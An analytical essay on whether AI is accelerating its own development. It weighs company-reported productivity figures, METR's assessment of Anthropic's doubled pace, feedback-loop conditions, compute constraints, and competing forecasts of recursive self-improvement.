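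### Does a fixed model set a ceiling?

A better scaffold lets a model use more of the ability it already has. With the starting scaffold of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same as its predecessor. The better editor and workflow tripled its score without changing its weights, so the starting scaffold must have kept the model from using much of its ability. Gains of this kind should run out once the scaffold no longer limits the model.

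The results on SWE-bench suggest that the model soon matters more than the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 50% after 80 rounds of rewriting, while Qwen3.6, a newer and fairly small model, scored 68% before any rewriting, though the two starting scaffolds may have differed. The evolved Qwen agent still failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro. A fixed model limits both the agent's work and its search for a better scaffold. Zhang and colleagues describe their system as "inherently limited" by the underlying model, and Liu and colleagues expect a model that reasons poorly to make poor use of even good evidence about its failures.

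But nobody has shown that there is a fixed level no scaffold can pass. Neither group ran its system long enough to find one, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve. There is also a simple reason why a ceiling might recede. Suppose that a model makes independent attempts at a problem and a reliable checker recognises a correct answer:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | After 100 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
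|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts looks incapable of solving it in any ordinary test, but a scaffold with enough compute to run the model many times will probably solve it. The apparent new ability is therefore partly an ability the model already had, which takes a great deal of compute to use. Repetition doesn't help if the model's chance of success is zero.

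Repetition is also a crude way to search. AlphaEvolve instead builds each attempt on earlier ones. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, beating a record that had stood since 1969. Reaching this method took 15 successive mutations. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known solution to about a fifth of more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The model could not have recalled these results from its training data, because nobody had found them before. Each small step may already have been within the model's ability, but most human discoveries also consist of steps that somebody was able to take.

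Drawing out a model's existing abilities and creating new ones are less distinct than they sound, because a scaffold can add information that the weights lack, through search results, experiments and a memory of past failures. It can also combine steps that the model would never put together in a single answer. The scaffold still needs a model that can propose steps worth trying and a way to measure progress. Where progress can be measured, a weaker model can produce surprisingly good results. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and did well for its cost with openly available models.

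In practice, compute will probably limit how far a scaffold can be improved. As the easy improvements run out, each further gain takes more attempts, more tests and more inference compute, and on a fixed stock of chips these compete with everything else the company does. A stronger model would reduce the compute needed for each gain. The obvious next step is to let the agent rewrite its own training program and produce a new model. Zhang and colleagues propose this but did not attempt it because of the compute required. The scaffold would then be used to improve the weights, so the loop would again depend on training runs.

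## Whether AI research is speeding up inside the companies now

Inside an AI company, better data, scaffolds and algorithms all feed into the same models, so experiments on one loop at a time don't show how much AI speeds up research overall. Outsiders trying to estimate the overall speedup depend largely on figures that the companies collect themselves and choose to publish.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

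*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) gives the fullest set of figures. The best known, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, is that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase. Lines merged per engineer per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Eight times as much code yields less than eight times as much research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is proportional to √(code × other work). If the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the lines add nothing, useful code increases only fourfold and output doubles. Such a discount is plausible because AI models often write longer programs than a person would for the same job, and when code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for dashboards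 and test scripts that they would never have written by hand.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its staff, who estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. People are bad at judging such gains. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now, but developers may still misjudge their effect. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and METR had doubts about even the lower figures. METR (2026) also concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*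 asks the company to define precisely what it thinks AI has accelerated, and recommends that an outsider run the survey.

Randomised trials now tend to underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. In a follow-up to its 2025 trial, METR (2026) found that the sample was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, presumably because they didn't want to risk having to do those tasks without it. The measured gain was therefore probably too low.

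Scored tests don't rely on self-report. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast, whereas a person takes four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. But code that can be sped up that much must have been very inefficient to begin with. AI's gains were small on code that experts had already optimised: 1% of Gemini's training time and about 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun. Cunningham and colleagues also find uneven results in the companies' recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models). Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

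Favaro and Clark also describe an open-ended safety project. In research of this kind by Wen and colleagues, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and did better than people in a limited comparison. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts that project among tasks that can be scored automatically, because the trained model's performance shows which attempts worked.

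Favaro and Clark's comparison of 129 research decisions is more direct evidence about judgement. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better choice 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 had only matched the human researchers. With 129 cases, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the lead. But it is often hard to know which choice was better without trying both, and running a research project takes much more than making one good decision.

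OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If it ended near the 12% that Anthropic reported for AI-driven research that month, it started at about 0.1%. OpenAI evidently values this work enough to give it chips that could have run experiments, but the figure doesn't show what the company gained. OpenAI also said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks in the later training of a smaller model, Luna. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this.

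### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Claude for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

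METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI systems "around twice as quickly", without mentioning well-specified tasks. The omission matters because companies train their models hardest on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, and found one on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

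The main public evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the most recent unreleased models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

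Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR offers two possible reasons. The index may understate Anthropic's earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index does understate the earlier scores, 1.4 is the better estimate.

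METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain. It thinks other factors contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Readers can't check the reasoning behind these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions affected them. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. Because METR saw this evidence, its estimate deserves more weight than the public index alone would justify, but it shouldn't be treated as settled.

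Anthropic had reached a similar number privately. In its public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra judges from METR's findings that the company had already crossed that threshold.

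### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled a company's overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from training compute, which grew no faster than before, so software has to supply the entire increase. If compute and software each supplied half of the earlier progress, software progress would now have to be three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to finding better software, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, tripling software progress takes nine (3²) times as much labour.

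The same steps applied to the rest of METR's range show how little the answer is fixed:

| Overall pace | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

These figures are based on the assumption that AI caused all of the acceleration. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and estimates that doubling the pace requires a fourfold to ninefold gain, then raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now report informally. The agreement lends the calculation some support, but surveys of this kind have a poor record, and the calculated figure depends heavily on how well labour is assumed to replace experiments.

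Cotra's tenfold gain is also hard to achieve. It means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. By Amdahl's law, the tasks they still do at the old speed, including deciding what to try, reading results and talking to each other, can have taken up no more than a tenth of their working time before the speedup. If AI is poor at research judgement, a gain this large seems unlikely unless judgement took very little of their time.

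### What happens when agents run the whole project

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents working without human guidance. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

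The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for chips, and the open web. It did nearly all the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the co-authors who made predictions beforehand expected it to get stuck in errors it could not fix.

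The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Each run began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human researchers had tried first. But the agent tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It asked AI reviewers for criticism, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

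In both runs, the agent spent less than half of its budget for model use, so a larger budget would probably have made no difference. The same was true of the agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, which ran out of good ideas while they still had money left.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. The scaffold is less likely to be the problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all the same failures in its own scaffold, Codex. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, so developers might be able to train agents to do such work by using the reviewers' verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning. But since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether those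 reviewers would recognise a good one.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let a coding agent choose even the research question, and the agent produced five complete papers. AI reviewers judged them to be at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty low. Nobody has compared those ratings with human decisions.

These failures don't contradict METR's finding. People at Anthropic can choose the direction and leave the execution to Claude, which may be enough to double the pace. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If it is mostly improving known scores, then even agents that can't write a paper a conference would accept could speed up a company's work a great deal.

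### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubled pace could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, or a single step up followed by a new steady rate. To judge which is more likely, Cunningham and colleagues fill in the condition for acceleration with data. They write it as a product of three terms:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency > 1

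The last term is estimated at 6.5. Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, has historically added 6.5 ECI points, and multiplying efficiency by the same amount should help as much. Efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means each ECI point must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

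Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from the fourfold figure that Anthropic's engineers reported in the Mythos Preview system card. They assume that AI added roughly nothing in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, so the gain per point is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%. At 15% per point, the gain over the same 16 points would have been nearly twelvefold. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger.

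The gap between 9% and 15% looks comfortable only as long as nobody changes the inputs. The tripling of efficiency comes from the study of pretraining that ended in 2023. With later estimates of efficiency, and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
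| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the estimate and the threshold are almost equal. But research effort has probably grown faster too, given what OpenAI reports about coding compute. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency grew sixfold, the threshold would be back at about 14%. The 6.5 figure is also based on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If some help only in larger training runs, the threshold for a company with fixed chips would be higher.

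The middle term is the weakest, because nobody has measured it. The fourfold figure is a self-report, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, and it refers to Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. They also suggest estimating the term without a survey, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of a better model, measured in extra copies of the old one. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues had no data for the share, but using Anthropic's 12% of research compute as a rough upper limit gives only 2 to 4% per point. This method assumes that the company divides its budget sensibly. The share is rising quickly, but even if one point is worth 30% more copies, the share would have to reach about half of all research spending to bring the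 term to 15%.

The newer staff reports don't clearly cross the threshold either. Between April and early November 2026, the reported gain rose from fourfold to about twelvefold. In those seven months the frontier would have risen about 8 ECI points at its earlier pace, or 16 at double that pace. The tripling is therefore an increase of about 14% per point at the earlier pace, or 7% at the doubled one. A faster rise in capability makes the feedback per point look weaker because the same research improvement is spread over more points.

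The most helpful measurement would be how much more research the same people complete after they switch to a new model. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies for the training compute of recent models, their spending on each research input, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Anthropic has proposed publishing measurements of AI's share of research and development, the oversight of agents, and the allocation of compute. Publishing such figures regularly would replace some of the guesses, though a count of work done by AI does not measure how much that work contributed.

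### What the speed-up says about compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Anthropic's supply of chips grew throughout the period METR studied, so it is still unclear what would have happened with no growth.

Suppose a company's effective compute used to double four times a year, twice because of larger training runs and twice because of better software. The pace then rises to eight doublings a year while training runs grow as before, so software accounts for six of the eight. If the company stopped adding chips, the six software doublings would continue at first, and its effective compute would still grow 50% faster than it originally did. But those doublings depended on a growing number of experiments, and perhaps on larger training runs that made new algorithms worthwhile. Whether they continued would depend on how much research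 could still improve the software with a fixed supply of chips.

The 9% estimate needs a correction for the same reason, since it treats a gain in each person's productivity as an equal gain in total research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as OpenAI's spending suggested, and compute for experiments is fixed, a fourfold gain in labour productivity multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Over 16 points, that is a gain of 3% per point, well below the lowest threshold in the table. The correction is too large if plentiful labour can largely replace experiments, but the evidence on that is inconclusive.

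According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence about a company that keeps buying chips but weaker evidence about one that has stopped, because a shortage of experiments might not appear until the company's supply of chips stops growing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The AI researchers also need their own chips, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows, and better models help pay for them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of that money buys more compute. The companies whose research is speeding up therefore have two feedback loops running at once, one through software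 and one through chips, and their published figures do not separate the two.

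## What each route implies for forecasts

If progress in AI follows compute, forecasters can rely mostly on facts about chip factories, power stations and budgets, many of which are public. Hyperscale data centres, for example, had about 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) expected 86. The experts' figure implies annual growth of about 17%, whereas training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year. Better chips, bigger budgets and a larger share of data centres for AI can make up the difference for some years. When they no longer can, a forecaster who takes this route would expect progress to slow.

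These figures matter much less if better software can sustain progress on its own. If improving software takes ever more experiments, its progress would also slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Otherwise, software would keep improving, and automated researchers might even make up for the lost growth in chips. People who agree about the past can therefore make very different forecasts of what would happen if chip growth stopped.

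### A forecast tied to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast how AI agents' time horizon will grow if software progress depends on experiments. The time horizon is METR's measure of the longest task an agent can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

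In Whitfill and colleagues' model, effective compute determines the time horizon, and algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only research input. If experimental compute grows by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. They also assume that training compute grows in step with experimental compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

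Researchers do not appear in this equation, so adding more of them, human or AI, could not speed up algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only loop and that others may contest it. They tested a different part of the model, the link between compute and ability, on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a training recipe but differ in compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon rose along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. This supports the link, but it is not evidence that algorithmic progress depends only on compute.

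The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projection, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Agents that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents with an 80% success rate would arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. The second milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown. For example, if the time horizon doubled every 7 months for five more doublings and every 14 months from then on, a milestone ten doublings away would come 35 months late, and one fifteen doublings away would come 70 months late.

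The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic fits this model badly, since METR does not attribute it to faster growth in training compute. The model could still explain the acceleration if experimental compute grew faster than training compute, which might have happened. But a simpler explanation comes from an appendix in which Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the equation. Progress then also depends on how fast labour grows, and AI labour has been growing very fast.

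### Three loops

AI could also help make the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and scaffolds. In the chip technology loop, it does the research now done by companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

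| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 to 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to refit factories, and many more to print the chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. Their software figure relies on the same comparison with human learning as Davidson and Houlden's estimate, and both would shrink if the first automated researcher took less compute to train. For chip technology, they assume that engineers can approach a physical limit on how little energy a computation needs, but chips of the present kind might improve only a hundredfold. For production, they assume that energy is captured on Earth, and solar power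 collected in space could add nine more orders of magnitude.

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Doubling all the inputs to chip research has historically produced roughly five doublings in computation per dollar, although those inputs included equipment as well as thought. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the loop accelerates if the robots also get slightly better. Leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

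Even if the software loop fades, progress could still explode later. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows. A second acceleration follows later, starting slowly because chips and factories take time to build. In the "gradual" scenario, the software loop never accelerates progress, and growth starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace before the chip loops speed it up. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

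The 90% figure deserves less weight than the software figures, which are also rough. Researchers have measured how fast software improves, but nobody has run a chip factory with robots that can also build the next factory.

### The loop through revenue

Another loop needs no robots and is already running. Better models earn more money, and companies spend much of it on chips.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, found in a 2026 update that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that gaining 15 points takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute. Revenue has therefore risen roughly in proportion to effective compute. Part of the rise surely came from people discovering what the models could already do, so the next tenfold increase in effective compute may raise revenue by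 less.

This loop is slower than the software loop because it has more steps. A company has to release the better model, win customers, and earn or borrow the money. Then it has to order chips and wait for others to build the factories, power supply and data centres. The company can grow faster for a while by buying chips that would have gone to others. Patel (2026) discusses this prospect with the chip analyst Dylan Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip than other buyers do, so they can outbid them. But outbidding doesn't increase the total supply, and a company that already has most of the world's chips can add more only about as fast as that supply grows.

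A slow loop can still tip the balance, as the late neutrons did in the Chicago reactor. Suppose that the return to research, r, is 0.8, so that software alone would fade, and that each 1% gain in efficiency eventually pays for s% more chips. Research effort then rises by (1 + s)%, because the company can run more experiments and more AI researchers, and the condition for acceleration becomes

r × (1 + s) > 1

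With r at 0.8, s only has to exceed 0.25. If revenue keeps rising in proportion to effective compute and companies keep spending a steady share of that revenue on research, s could easily be that high, unless demand drives up the price of chips.

The revenue of frontier AI companies cannot keep growing 4.1-fold a year for long. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put that revenue at about $20 billion and found that at this rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Until growth slows, the loop through revenue could produce accelerating RSI, but only with ever more compute.

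### How fast software alone could go

Davidson and Houlden estimate that once AI has taken over all the research, a software-only acceleration would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They measure these years at the recent pace of progress, which came from both chips and software.

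At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by a thousand, and ten years multiplies it by ten billion. They estimate that software can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so a ceiling near the bottom of that range would rule out ten years of progress whatever the value of r. The 60% chance of three years of progress in one is different from their 60% chance that progress accelerates, because a company could get three years of progress in one from the jump in research labour when AI takes over, even if the pace then declined.

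These estimates start from full automation and don't predict when it will happen. The AI Futures Model also covers the years before full automation, and it allows the supply of chips to keep growing. The first of its three stages ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The third covers the period after human researchers become obsolete.

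In that third stage, the supply of chips for experiments increasingly limits the gains from better coding, so the fastest accelerations depend on research taste. In 38% of the simulations that the AI Futures Project ran in December 2025, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so the acceleration would fade without more chips.

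Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, nevertheless put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. The model had given 26% and 43% with Lifland's own inputs. Lifland raised the three-year figure so much mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

Forecast dates for the Automated Coder have moved earlier in newer versions of the model. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later update that fitted revenue to capability moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. It estimated the date in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, revenue, and the speed-up AI gives programmers.

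In a simplified version of the third method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above their original speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI now made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give about 44 months.

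All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the AI Futures Project and made its forecasters somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast acceleration, because the model now accounts for the training run needed to turn a better method into a better AI. The model's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A third forecaster in the group, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, both lower than the model's figures.

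METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and predicts high levels of automation without an early leap in coding or taste. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. These results depend on continued growth in compute, so they do not apply to a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing.

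### Lambert and Naam on why the loop may be too weak

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, accepts that AI will become central to its own development but doubts that this leads to a fast takeoff. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) identifies three assumptions in the usual idea of recursive self-improvement: models can keep producing better models, each improvement makes the next one larger, and the loop runs without losing efficiency. He expects all three to fail because of friction. For example, as companies add agents and compute, the agents increasingly repeat one another's work. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

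Part of the argument is the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The passage Lambert quotes cites patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI research, since companies patent things for many reasons and every inventor in the data was human.

Lambert's argument from experience with training models is stronger. An agent can lower one test loss or raise one reward, but a model with a lower loss is not always more useful to users. The best researchers make many ideas work together and have to watch many measures at once. Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training to the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks. An agent could therefore make quick progress on a benchmark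 of AI research and still be far from replacing the researchers.

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress, and that ideas get harder to find. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to keep progress from slowing. Naam still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

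On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would have to be only 1.7 times stronger, but correcting for a fixed supply of chips for experiments raises that to about five times. A gap as large as Naam's is therefore plausible for a company that has stopped adding chips, but looks too pessimistic for one that keeps buying them.

Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding on Anthropic, published in November, weakens any claim that progress has not sped up at all, but a weak loop can also double the pace once.

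### Patel's opposite forecast

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. But in November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

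Patel cites METR's finding and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Neither figure measures how much the AI's work contributed.

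The main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful new questions, but replies that AI solved the problem without that ability. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want recipes that work. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might be enough to find many such recipes. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining already known ideas.

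The comparison between mathematics and AI research leaves out how much compute a test takes. A computer can check a finished proof with little compute, whereas testing a training method at frontier scale takes a great many chips. Mathematics shows how fast AI can progress when trying an idea takes almost no compute, so it is a good preview only of the AI research that small experiments can settle.

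Critics also objected that somebody has to define a measure before AI can improve it. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that suitable measures exist. In pretraining, the loss on unseen text directly measures progress. Other tests could measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 writing can work out general relativity. Better learning methods also tend to work outside the field that produced them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

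This is a fair answer to the claim that progress in AI research cannot be measured. Lambert's objection is harder to answer, because researchers have to improve many measures together and a low loss does not guarantee a useful model. Patel's more ambitious tests are also expensive. His relativity test requires training a whole model on old books.

### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

Lambert and Patel could both be partly right, because AI might improve very quickly at tasks that software can check and slowly at others. Lambert predicted in October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), that models would be superhuman within a few years at engineering the large systems of chips that train AI. That would make experiments much easier, but Lambert does not expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

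Patel agrees that present models are narrow. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems and still cannot replace Patel's video editor. But it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did, and Patel expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year. Whether that happens depends on what the automated researchers improve. A better learning algorithm would help with video editing as well as mathematics, while ten thousand more RL environments for mathematics might help only with mathematics.

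Progress can also come in spurts. Suppose that research has five steps, each taking a fifth of the time, and AI cuts the time for each step to zero, one after another. Over the first four steps, the pace rises to 1.25, 1.67, 2.5 and then 5 times the original. Between rises it stays level, or declines as ideas get harder to find. Most of the gain comes at the end, so three small rises early on don't imply that later ones will be small.

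Nobody knows which step will be the last. Halstead suspects it may be trustworthiness, since people have to check the work of an AI whose reports they can't rely on. Research taste looks less likely to be last than it did, because Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites. Those tasks had checkable answers, though, so the results don't show how well it would choose among questions that have no checkable answers.

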